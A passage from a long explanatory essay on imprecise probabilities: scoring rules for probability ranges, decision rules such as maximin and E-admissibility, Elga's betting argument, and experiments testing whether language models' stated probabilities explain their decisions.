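| Nearer end, plus 0.5 times the width | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Scoring a probability range by its midpoint gives no reason to prefer one range over another with the same midpoint. Averaging the scores of the two ends gives the range a worse score than its midpoint whatever the outcome, so it rewards false precision. Scoring only the end nearer the outcome gives a perfect score to anyone who answers "0 to 1" to every question.

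Adding a penalty proportional to the width of the reported range does not make honesty the best policy for both forecasters with exact credences and forecasters with imprecise ones. At a rate of 0.4, a forecaster who is certain that a coin is fair gets a lower expected penalty by reporting a range of 0.4 to 0.6 than by reporting exactly 0.5. At a rate of 0.5 or above, an exact report has the lowest expected penalty whatever probability we use to calculate it, so a forecaster with an imprecise credence has no incentive to report a range. Rates between 0.4 and 0.5 also fail to make both kinds of forecaster honest.

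Forecasters do use scores for intervals. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, gives the example of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of case numbers, hospital admissions and deaths. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $x$, its interval score is

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,0).$$

The first term penalises width, and the others penalise a miss in proportion to its size. When $\alpha=0.1$, a forecaster who has a single probability distribution over case numbers does best by reporting its middle 90 per cent, which is a range of case numbers rather than a range of probabilities.

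The same formula fails for a yes-or-no event, where $x$ can only be 1 or 0. With $\alpha=0.1$, anyone whose credence is between 0.05 and 0.95 does best by reporting "0 to 1", which gets a penalty of 1 whatever happens. Someone who honestly reports a credence of exactly 0.5 gets a penalty of 10.

### The impossibility result

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane studied whether any score could avoid these problems. They proved that no score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper if it is a single real number that changes continuously with the report and depends only on the report and the outcome.

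A strictly proper score must give someone who believes a range some reason to prefer reporting it to reporting any other, so no other report can do at least as well whatever happens. Suppose two ranges for the chance of rain, A and B, had the same penalty if it rained. One of them, say A, would do at least as well as B if it stayed dry, so someone who believed B would have no reason to report it. A strictly proper score must therefore give every range a different penalty for rain.

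A continuous score must give some two different ranges the same penalty if it rains. Suppose the range 0.1 to 0.3 changes gradually to 0.7 to 0.9. One route raises both ends together, through 0.4 to 0.6. Another raises the upper end first and then the lower end, through 0.1 to 0.9. The two routes share only their first and last ranges. Along each route, the penalty must pass through every value between the penalties at the start and the finish, so a range on one route has the same penalty as a different range on the other. Single probabilities avoid this problem because there is only one direct route from 0.2 to 0.8.

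### Changing the score or the assumptions

Philosophers use the same mathematics to ask whether a concern for accuracy can ever justify an imprecise credence, treating the penalty as a measure of how far a belief is from the truth. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) considers which assumption to abandon. Dropping continuity does not help much, because the score would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties does not help either.

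Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to weaken the requirement that the honest report be uniquely best. They propose that rational believers must regard their own credences as rational but may regard others as equally good. They add some further conditions, such as that a range scores better if all its members are closer to the truth, and prove that every range must then score exactly the same as some single number within it. One example is the midpoint score, which gives a range the same score as its midpoint. They accept that this score would be useless to an experimenter trying to find out what someone believes.

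They don't think this undermines imprecise credences, because the usual argument for such credences is about the quality of evidence. A historian may know that President Chester Arthur had mutton chops, while someone else believes it only because they think every nineteenth-century president had them. The two beliefs are equally accurate, though one has much better support.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar result while assuming continuity only for single probabilities. Suppose a range for heads gets a penalty of 0.16 if the coin lands heads. Under the squared-error score, an exact credence of 0.6 gets the same penalty for heads, and 0.36 for tails. If the range's penalty for tails were not also 0.36, whichever of the two had the higher penalty for tails would never do better than the other and would sometimes do worse. Schoenfield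 assumes that no coherent belief can be inferior in this way, so the penalties for tails must be equal. Some exact credence is therefore always as accurate as the range, and accuracy cannot require anyone to have an imprecise credence about the mystery coin. If the evidence does require one, rationality involves more than pursuing accuracy.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends both imprecise credences and the view that belief aims at accuracy, has responded that a range's inaccuracy could be the set of penalties for all the probabilities in it, rather than a single number. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, describe a problem with a natural version of this idea, on which one belief is more accurate than another only if every probability in the first is more accurate than every probability in the second. In their example, Delia has a credence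 of 0.1 in intelligent life on other planets but would enjoy believing in it. She moves to the range 0 to 1, which is no less accurate than 0.1 because it contains 0.1. She then moves to 0.9, which is no less accurate than the range because the range contains 0.9. She has no accuracy-based reason to object to either step, even though she has gained no evidence.

Builes and colleagues instead judge credences by the guesses they permit when someone has to choose between two claims. Under their approach, Delia has a reason not to exchange 0.1 for a range, but someone with a range has no reason not to switch to a number inside it, so the incentive to report a range is still missing.

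Seidenfeld and colleagues proposed another alternative to a single-number score. It uses ranked criteria, where a lower-ranked criterion matters only if the reports tie on the higher one. Konek notes that this score is strictly proper for the lower and upper probability of one event, but argues that many applications need a smooth, single-number score.

Konek's own approach scores a range by the bets it endorses. The score adds up two kinds of error, endorsing bets that lose and failing to endorse bets that win, and can give more weight to one than to the other. For a problem with three possible outcomes, Konek shows how to build a score around a chosen credal set so that no other report beats it in every case. But an experimenter who wants to discover a forecaster's credal set does not know which one to build the score around. Konek accepts that such scores also leave room for tactical reports,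 which are a problem for anyone trying to measure belief. He thinks these reports are sometimes desirable, for example when health officials want forecasters to be more cautious than they naturally are.

### Telling the forecaster how the range will be used

*Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* points out that whether imprecision is beneficial depends on the range's accuracy and also on the rule for choosing when the probabilities in the range favor different options. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) make that rule part of the agreement between a forecaster and the decision-maker who uses the forecast.

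They first show what happens without such an agreement, if the honest report must have at least as high an expected payment as any other report under every probability in the credal set. A completely ignorant forecaster's honest report is "0 to 1", so it must have at least as high an expected payment as "0.7", even when we calculate both with a probability of 0.7. But for someone who believes exactly 0.7, the honest report is "0.7", so its expected payment must be at least as high as that of "0 to 1". The two reports must therefore have equal expected payments at 0.7. The same argument applies to every other probability, so the payment cannot depend on the report.

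Under their scheme, the decision-maker first announces an aggregation rule, which combines the expected values from all the members of a set into one. It might take their average, or use only the lowest, as maximin does. The forecaster then reports a set, and the decision-maker applies the rule to it and chooses the best action. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the decision-maker's gain or loss:

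$$\text{payment}=k\,u(a,o)+c,$$

where $u(a,o)$ is the value of action $a$ when the outcome is $o$, $k$ is the forecaster's share and $c$ is the fee. If the forecaster uses the announced rule too, an honest report leads the decision-maker to the action that the forecaster considers best. No lie can improve on that.

However, some lies do just as well. Suppose the decision-maker has to set a dial between 0 and 1, and loses the squared distance between the setting and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). The best setting for a single probability is that probability. If the announced rule gives equal weight to the two ends of the range, reports of "0.4 to 0.6", "exactly 0.5" and "0 to 1" all lead to a setting of 0.5. Under maximin, any range that includes 0.5 leads to that setting. Singh and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every announced rule that respects unanimous preferences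 among the members of the set.

Their solution is a lottery. The decision-maker announces the chances of using various weightings, but draws one only after the forecaster has reported. In a simplified version, the decision-maker tosses a coin and sets the dial to the lower end of the reported range on heads and the upper end on tails. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.4 to 0.6 and reports that range. If the coin lands heads, the dial goes to 0.4, and the forecaster, now using a probability of 0.4 for rain, expects a loss of 0.24. If it lands tails, the setting and the probability are both 0.6, and the expected loss is again 0.24. Reporting exactly 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.25 either way. Changing either end of the range raises the expected loss above 0.24, so the honest range is the only best report.

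Singh and colleagues give every weighting some chance of being drawn, and prove that an honest report is then strictly best. In a simulation with the same belief of 0.4 to 0.6, only the true range got the highest expected score under the lottery. The decision must also be one where different probabilities have different best actions. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella would not work, because the same choice may be best at 0.6 and at 0.7.

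The scheme also depends on how the forecaster thinks about the lottery. In the example, the forecaster must use 0.4 as the probability of rain when the coin lands heads and 0.6 when it lands tails, although the coin has no connection with the weather. Averaged over the two coin results, the honest range gives a loss of 0.26 whether or not it rains, while reporting exactly 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. A forecaster who uses the same probability of rain for both coin results will therefore prefer the false report of 0.5. The scheme rewards honesty only for forecasters who let the drawn weighting settle their own indecision as well as the decision-maker's.

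### What this means for training models

A model in training does not meet that condition automatically. In reinforcement learning, the model tries various answers and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The algorithm uses the rewards actually given, not the model's view of its prospects. In the dial example, it would gradually teach the model to replace "0.4 to 0.6" with "exactly 0.5", because that lowers the average loss from 0.26 to 0.25. Averaged over the coin toss, the loss equals the average squared error of the two ends, so the impossibility result applies again. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

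Other training methods face a similar obstacle. Konek points out that standard neural network training requires a penalty that is a single number and varies smoothly, so that the software can calculate which small changes to the network would reduce it. No strictly proper score for ranges meets both conditions. Reinforcement learning can use rewards that change abruptly, but it normally still reduces them to a single number.

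Neither pre-training nor later training in forecasting directly rewards a language model for giving an honest probability range. Pre-training applies the logarithmic score to a single probability distribution over the next token. When developers train a model to forecast, they can apply the squared-error score to its stated probabilities, which pushes those probabilities towards the frequencies of the events. One rainy day is evidence about the chance of rain, but it doesn't show whether "0.4 to 0.6" accurately described the forecaster's belief.

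Models plausibly learn to state ranges largely from human text, since pre-training rewards them for predicting phrases like "somewhere between 30 and 60 per cent" where people would use them. Later training may strengthen the habit if the people or models rating the answers give careful hedging higher ratings. Dai and colleagues' small model, for example, learned the widths of its ranges largely from human forecasts.

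Ranges learned this way could still be informative if the model also learns the human habit of widening them when evidence is scarce, as GPT-5-mini perhaps did in the letter-shifting task. A model might also report its beliefs honestly without being specifically rewarded for it, just as the people in the dementia survey gave ranges although nobody scored their answers.

Developers could reward ranges in problems where the evidence determines the correct range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe an urn with ten balls, three known to be red and the rest of unknown colour. The probability of drawing a red ball must be at least 0.3 and could be as high as 1. A reward for stating those bounds avoids the impossibility result because it depends on the evidence about the urn, not on the colour of the ball drawn. The model would learn to work out the range that the evidence supports, which may differ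 from reporting a range it already believes. If it then gave wide ranges for elections or medical forecasts, where nobody can supply the correct bounds, researchers would still have to find out whether it had an imprecise credence or was applying what it had learned from the urn problems.

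## How an agent with a set of probabilities chooses

If a model's stated ranges are hard to verify, its choices may be better evidence of what it believes. The standard rule for an agent with a single credence is to choose the option with the highest expected value. For an agent with a credal set, an option's expected value depends on which probability in the set is used, so different probabilities may favour different options. Theorists disagree about what the agent should do then, so an imprecise credence implies particular choices only when combined with a decision rule.

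### Five rules and three options

An agent whose range of probabilities for X is 0.3 to 0.7 can take one of three options. A pays 100 if X is true and nothing otherwise. B pays 100 if X is false and nothing otherwise. C pays 40 for certain. The expected values of A and B each lie between 30 and 70, depending on the probability of X. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares five rules such an agent might use.

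| Rule | An option is acceptable if | Acceptable here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | no other option has a higher lowest expected value | C |
| Maximax | no other option has a higher highest expected value | A, B |
| E-admissibility | it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set | A, B |
| Maximality | no single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set | A, B, C |
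| Interval dominance | no alternative's lowest expected value exceeds its highest | A, B, C |

C satisfies maximin because it is worth 40, while A and B are each worth only 30 at worst. But C is not E-admissible, because it is never the best of the three. A is worth at least 50 if the probability of X is at least 0.5, and B is worth more than 50 otherwise. Maximality still allows C because neither A nor B is better than C at every probability in the set. A is worth less than C when the probability is below 0.4, and B is worth less than C when it is above 0.6. An agent with a precise credence of 0.5 in X would take A or B.

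Interval dominance is the weakest of the five rules. For example, option D pays 90 if X is true and 2 otherwise. Maximality rejects D because A has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Interval dominance keeps D because its highest expected value is 63.6, and no other option's lowest expected value is that high.

Isaac Levi defends E-admissibility against maximality, which Peter Walley endorsed. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), Levi objects that maximality ignores relevant information about how good the options are. If C paid 55 instead of 40, it would be the best option for any probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and so would become E-admissible. Maximality allows all three options in both cases. Troffaes adds that an agent could toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, which has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability of X. Once the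 coin toss is available, maximality also rejects C. Walley made a similar point earlier, and Levi replied that most decisions do not offer all such mixtures.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proved that an agent chooses as if by maximin with some credal set if its preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is that the agent can rank any two options. Another, called uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, maximin values A and B at 30 each but the coin toss between them at 50. A maximin agent can therefore have imprecise beliefs and still rank all its options.

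Levi also lets an agent use maximin to break ties among the E-admissible options, which leads to an unusual pattern. Offered only A and C, the agent takes C, because both are E-admissible and C is worth more in the worst case. It also takes C over B. But when all three are available, C is no longer E-admissible, and the agent takes A or B. No precise believer who maximises expected value would choose C over A and also over B. A very cautious precise believer might, but would then also choose C from all three. The pattern would therefore be good evidence of imprecision if a model showed it consistently and did not change its choices whenever options were added.

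To predict an agent's choices, a researcher also needs to know more than the range of probabilities for each event. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) describes someone who judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements give a win a range of 1/3 to 1/2, a draw 1/4 to 1/2, and a loss 0 to 1/3. Suppose this person is offered a bet that gains 60 on a win and loses 60 on a draw. Its lowest expected value is 0, because a win is at least as likely as a draw. But the ranges alone also allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw, which would give the bet an expected value of −10. A researcher who had only the ranges might therefore expect a maximin agent to refuse the bet even with 5 added to every outcome, when the agent would accept it.

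### Buying and selling prices

Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* describes Walley's interpretation, in which a lower probability corresponds to the highest price at which an agent will buy a bet, and an upper probability to the lowest price at which it will sell. In one example, a game-show contestant will win 10,000 euros for drawing a green ball and 5,000 for a red one, but has no idea how many there are of each. The contestant might pay at most 5,000 euros to play, but refuse to sell the prize for less than 10,000 before seeing the ball's colour.

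Whether we should expect such a gap depends on the rule and the kind of sale. The table shows prices for a ticket that pays 100 if X is true, using the same probability range of 0.3 to 0.7. Issuing a ticket means taking money now and promising to pay 100 if X turns out to be true.

| Agent | Highest price to buy | Lowest price to sell a ticket it owns | Lowest price to issue one |
|---|---|---|---|
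| Precise at 0.5, maximises expected value | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Maximin | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Maximax | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Trades only if better off under every probability | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Precise at 0.5, risk-averse | 30 | 30 | 70 |

A maximin agent that owns a ticket will sell it for anything above 30, because keeping it is worth 30 at worst. The gap appears only when the agent issues a ticket, because the worst case is then that X has a probability of 0.7. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance allow the agent either to trade or to refuse at any price between 30 and 70. They predict a gap only if the agent also refuses every trade that isn't clearly better, as in the fourth row.

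The last row shows a risk-averse agent, which will accept less than a gamble's expected value to avoid the gamble. With the right degree of risk aversion, it gives the same prices as the maximin agent. Repeating the questions with a fair coin would distinguish the two agents. The maximin agent's prices would all be 50, since the coin has known odds, while the risk-averse agent's would not change.

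A model might also have learned to haggle, and so quote low prices when buying and high ones when selling. Or it may be suspicious of the bet, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, in discussing bets with unknown odds, that people may suspect that anyone who offers them a bet knows something they don't. An agent with precise credences and this suspicion would demand better terms both when buying and when selling, and perhaps more so for unfamiliar events than for coins. Random pricing errors are easier to rule out, because they would make the buying price higher than the selling price about as often as lower.

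### The sweetening test

A small bonus can help show whether an agent finds two options equally good or cannot compare them. Adding 1 to every payoff of A gives an option, A+1, that pays 101 if X is true and 1 otherwise. An agent with a precise credence of 0.5 finds A and B equally good, so it prefers A+1 to B. For an agent whose probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.7, A+1 is worth 39 less than B at one end of the range and 41 more at the other. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance therefore still allow both options. The agent must take the improved A only if the bonus exceeds 40.

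Under maximin, by contrast, A+1 is worth 31 at worst and B only 30, so even the smallest bonus is enough to make the agent choose A+1. Maximax also favors A+1. A model can therefore have a wide credal set and still respond to the bonus as an agent with precise credences would.

The test is also harder to run than it sounds. A model that has to choose will always name one of the options, so the evidence has to come from how often it picks the improved A as the bonus grows. The table shows the expected percentages for several kinds of agent. The noisy agent picks the improved A with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/10})$, where $d$ is the difference in expected value.

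| Agent | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise at 0.5, without noise | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Maximin | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Precise at 0.5, noisy | 52 | 88 | 99 |
| Uses a random probability from 0.3 to 0.7 in each run | 51 | 75 | 100 |
| Chooses at random between options it cannot compare | 50 | 50 | 100 |

With a bonus of 1, the last three agents are almost impossible to tell apart, so a single small bonus that makes no difference is weak evidence of imprecision. A plateau that ends abruptly at a large bonus is much better evidence, and the point where it ends indicates the width of the range.

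The researcher should also add the bonus to each option in turn. A precise believer at 0.45 values A at 45 and B at 55, so a bonus of 1 on A would not change its choice. But it would choose B every time, with or without a bonus, and an agent with no preference would have no reason to do that. The researcher also has to vary the order of the options, because a model that always picks the first one would ignore the bonus too. Risk aversion is less of a problem here than with prices. A precise believer at 0.5 prefers A+1 to B however much it dislikes risk, since A+1 has the same chance of winning and pays 1 more whether it wins or loses.

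The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* applies the same idea to evidence instead of payoffs. Its example is a person who cannot say whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of a global catastrophe, and who gives some weight to the 34,000 signatures on an open letter for a pause. Another 6,000 signatures would slightly strengthen the case for a pause, but the person might still be unable to say whether it would raise or lower the risk. Someone who had judged the two outcomes exactly equally likely would have to favour a pause after the same increase.

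### Deferring a decision

An agent that cannot compare its options may want to put off the choice, but so may many precise believers. If an agent could pay 5 to learn whether X is true before choosing between A and B, it would be sure of ending up with 95, and a precise believer at 0.5 would accept that offer. A model's request for more information is therefore not in itself a sign of imprecision. A model may also suggest consulting an expert because it has learned to, or request clarification because the question is underspecified.

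It would be more revealing if an agent paid to hand over the decision without learning anything. If the only options are A and B, a maximin agent values each at 30 but values letting a coin decide at 50, so it would pay up to 20 for the coin toss. A precise believer would pay nothing for it, even if risk-averse, because at a credence of 0.5 the coin toss gives the same chance of winning 100 as A or B, and at any other credence one of the two gives a better chance. E-admissibility allows the agent to use the coin if it is free but not to pay for it, while maximality allows payments of up to 20.

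Some imprecise agents will even pay to avoid information, as Elga (2012) notes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. For example, a maximin agent that knows nothing about X might have to choose between 40 for certain and a ticket that pays 100 if the painted coin from the discussion of dilation landed heads. Before it looks at the coin, it gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, so it values the ticket at 50 and chooses it. If it looks, its range for heads widens to everything between 0 and 1, whichever side is up. The ticket's worst-case expected value is then 0, so the agent takes the 40. Knowing this in advance, it would pay up to 10 not to look. A precise believer who maximises expected value never has a reason to pay to avoid relevant evidence, so this behaviour would be striking in a model that otherwise chose to get more information.

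### Elga's argument that credences should be precise

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that no decision rule for imprecise credences is satisfactory. He imagines that someone offers you two bets in quick succession, and that you know about both from the start. The bet against rain wins $15 if tomorrow is dry and loses $10 if it rains. The bet on rain wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it is dry. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. You care only about money, and you will learn nothing about the weather between the two offers.

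A precise believer who maximises expected value takes the bet against rain if their credence in rain is below 0.6, and the bet on rain if it is above 0.4. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions, so a precise believer never refuses both bets. But if your credence in rain is the range 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the bet against rain ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the bet on rain from −$7.50 to $10. If you consider the bets one at a time, E-admissibility and maximality allow you to refuse each of them, so you can end up with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed you $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this.

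One way to prevent it is to evaluate bets by the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too unclear to support a credence of exactly 0.45 is also too unclear to require a price of exactly $45 for a $100 ticket. Another way is to say that refusing the bet against rain narrows your range to 0.6 to 0.8, so that you then accept the bet on rain. But then an undecided person who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence. A third way is to require consistency across the whole sequence of choices. Elga replies that once you have refused the first bet, the second has the same possible payoffs as if you had never been offered the first, so your refusal should make no difference if money is all you care about.

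Maximin escapes the argument if the agent looks ahead. Once the agent holds the bet against rain, adding the bet on rain raises its worst expected result from −$5 to a sure $5, so it will accept. If it refuses the bet against rain, it will also refuse the bet on rain, which alone has a worst expected result of −$7.50. Its first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so it takes both bets. Elga conceded this in the errata, but objected that the rule can make people pay to avoid information.

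Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, observes that looking ahead helps only if the agent can predict its own later choice. Rules like E-admissibility leave that choice open, so the agent can't predict it. Mahtani also argues that people with imprecise credences bet in unstable ways, which undermines the looking-ahead reply for maximin and similar rules as well.

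Other defenders of imprecise credences accept that refusing both bets can be rational. Walley raised a similar worry, and Levi answered that an agent who expects both offers should consider them together. Taking both bets is then worth $5 and refusing both is worth nothing, so all five rules forbid refusing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the lack of a satisfactory decision rule would not show that the beliefs were at fault. Elga's reasoning would also imply that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong.

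The dispute is about what a perfectly rational agent would do. If Elga is right, a language model with imprecise credences is not perfectly rational, but it may still have them. Researchers could also offer a model the two bets as an experiment, though refusing both would not establish that its credences are imprecise. An agent with a precise credence of 0.5 values each bet at $2.50, but it might refuse both if it disliked risk and considered each bet alone. To check whether a model had overlooked the sure gain, a researcher could offer it all four combinations of accepting and refusing in a single question.

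### Imprecise agents that look precise

Some agents with wide credal sets would pass for precise believers in most experiments. A maximin agent ranks all its options, responds to the smallest bonus and, if it looks ahead, takes both of Elga's bets. Suppose its probabilities for X range from 0.3 to 0.7. If every bet in an experiment pays out when X is true, the worst case is always that X has a probability of 0.3, so the agent's choices fit a precise credence of 0.3. The experiment can detect the set only if it also includes bets that pay out when X is false, because the agent treats not-X as having a probability of 0.3 too, and the two probabilities add up to only 0.6.

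An agent that always uses the midpoint of its range looks precise about any single event, but its answers about several events may reveal its imprecision. In the coherent ranges given earlier for a football team's next match, the midpoints for a win, a draw and a loss are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3, which add up to 0.95. If the agent priced three tickets one by one, each paying 100 on a different result, it would value them at a total of 95, although together they are certain to pay 100.

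Imprecise credences are hardest to detect in an agent that silently picks one probability distribution from its set and maximises expected value with it. *Should you go with your best guess?* points out that having to choose does not make a belief precise, since people can settle an undecided question on other grounds. Levi likewise holds that an agent who takes an E-admissible option is not committed to the probability that favours it, and may use a different one next time. A model that picked a new distribution in each conversation would appear to have a single credence with some noise. If it picked the same one every time, it would choose exactly as a precise believer does, and only its stated ranges or internal states could reveal the rest of the set.

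## Whether a single probability explains a model's choices

If a credal set affects a model's choices, a single probability may fail to explain some of them. Two studies show how much one number can explain. Yamin and colleagues test whether the probability a model states could be the belief behind its decisions. Smolin and Wilder infer a hidden number from many answers at once. Both teams wanted to know whether models have coherent beliefs at all. Neither was looking for credal sets, but their results are relevant to those too.

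### Testing the stated probability

Yamin and colleagues propose two conditions that a stated probability must meet if it is the belief behind a model's decisions. The first is that once we know the stated probability, we should learn nothing more about what is true from the decision. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model must have had information that the 30 per cent did not reflect.

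The second condition is that decisions should move in step with the probability. As the stated probability of a disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better when the patient has it. With only two actions, this means that the share of positive diagnoses should never fall. With more than two, each action $a$ gets a value $d_a$, which measures how much better the action is when the disease is present than when it is absent. If $q_a(p)$ is how often the model takes action $a$ after stating probability $p$, the average

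$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must not fall as $p$ rises. The researchers do not know what the model values, so they look for any set of values that would satisfy the condition.

Both conditions hold for a broad class of agents that pursue some goal with a degree of randomness, so a model can meet them without maximising expected value exactly. Yamin and colleagues also prove a near converse. If a model meets both conditions, an agent of roughly this kind that believed the stated probabilities could have behaved identically. They describe meeting the conditions as failing to refute the stated belief, since a skilled deceiver could meet them too. The class includes some agents that prepare for the worst case, but these agents are unsure about payoffs rather than about the probability of the disease.

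The team tested both conditions on four medical tasks. Two used real data, on structural heart disease and on diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatrician had built, one for patients with fever and one for crying patients. The team asked the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, for 200 cases per task with five repetitions. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

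All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failures, the team trained one statistical model to predict a patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
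|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

Llama's decisions contained the most information missing from its stated probabilities. For the other models, the average reduction was only 5 or 6 per cent, and most of it came from the heart disease task. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies did not make the first condition hold.

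The models did better on the second condition. In nine of the 16 combinations, decisions clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six others, the data were also compatible with no movement between some neighbouring probabilities. Only Llama's decisions on the fever task clearly moved in the wrong direction.

A model with imprecise credences that had to state one number could fail the first condition if the width of its range carried information about the patient. But a model with precise credences could also fail it if its reports were noisy. Suppose a model has accurate credences of 0.2 for one patient and 0.6 for another, but happens to report 0.4 for both. In a separate conversation, it diagnoses only the second patient. Its decisions then contain information that its reports don't, although it has a single credence about each patient. The models' answers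 varied when the team repeated the same prompt, so noise may explain some of the failures. It would be fairer to test for a single credence by inferring it from several answers.

### One hidden number behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder did this with 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the game of Werewolf and social science experiments. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and sent each model 16 separate prompts per case. In three of the prompts, they asked how likely the event was, once as a number, once on a five-point verbal scale and once as a choice between five probability bands. In the other 13, they asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 used three framings.

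| Framing | Example from the kidney disease prompts |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 if not, or decline and get 0 |
| Error costs | Missing a patient with the disease costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |

Each framing had four versions, in which the gain from a winning bet, or the relative harm of a missed case, was $r$ = 2, 4, 9 or 19. An agent that has a single probability and maximises expected value should act when that probability is above $1/(r+1)$, which is 33.3, 20, 10 or 5 per cent in every framing.

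The statistical model gives each case one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies randomly around $z$. For decision $j$, the chance that the language model acts (by screening the patient or accepting the bet, for example) is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j+b_j\,\ell)}},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad b_j>0.$$

The value of $b_j$ determines how sharply the decision depends on the hidden number, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ together determine the level at which the language model switches from declining to acting. Both can differ between prompts but are the same for every case. Because $b_j$ must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely.

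After fitting these values, Smolin and Wilder tested them on the fifth of cases they had set aside. They inferred each hidden number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, roughly in line with their general ability. Their decisions depended only loosely on the hidden number, while the strongest models came close to switching decisions at a fixed value of it.

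The predictions for the most capable models also worked in new settings. The researchers used the same $a$ and $b$ for all framings, and fitted them without data from the framing or subject area they were predicting. The hidden number still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in decisions. A single stated probability did nearly as well as all the other answers together, and for the best models it gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance above chance.

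In the result most relevant to credal sets, reported in the supplement, Smolin and Wilder gave each case a second hidden number that could push any decision in either direction. The predictions barely changed across all 27 combinations of model and subject area. Allowing a more flexible relationship between the hidden number and the decisions did not improve the predictions either.

Adding a second number to the single probability did not improve predictions of a model's choices, which is the strongest evidence so far against imprecise credences in language models. An imprecise credence is a range of probabilities, and decision rules like maximin can depend on both ends of the range. If a model's ranges were wider for some patients than for others with the same midpoint, and the width affected its decisions, the second number should have improved the predictions.

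### What a good fit leaves open

All the bets in the experiment are on the event, so a maximin agent's betting decisions would depend only on its lower probability. The error-cost prompts are more revealing because a maximin agent's choice in them depends on both ends of its probability range. The worst case for screening is that the disease is unlikely, and the worst case for not screening is that it is likely.

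Suppose the agent's range has midpoint $m$ and runs from $m-h$ to $m+h$. In the worst case, a bet that gains $r$ or loses 1 has an expected value of

$$r(m-h)-(1-m+h)=(r+1)(m-h)-1.$$

Declining is worth exactly 0, so the agent accepts if

$$m\ge\frac{1}{r+1}+h.$$

Under error costs, neither option is safe. Screening has an expected cost of at most $1-m+h$, and not screening has an expected cost of at most $r(m+h)$. The agent screens if the first of these is smaller, which means that

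$$m>\frac{1-h(r-1)}{r+1}.$$

For $r=2$ and $h=0.1$, the imprecise agent needs a midpoint of at least 0.43 to accept the bet but only 0.30 to screen. The table compares these thresholds with those of a precise but risk-averse agent whose utility for $x$ points is $-e^{-0.29x}$.

| $r$ | Risk-neutral threshold | Maximin, bet | Maximin, error costs | Risk-averse, bet | Risk-averse, error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
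| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | always acts | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | always acts | 0.25 | below 0.01 |

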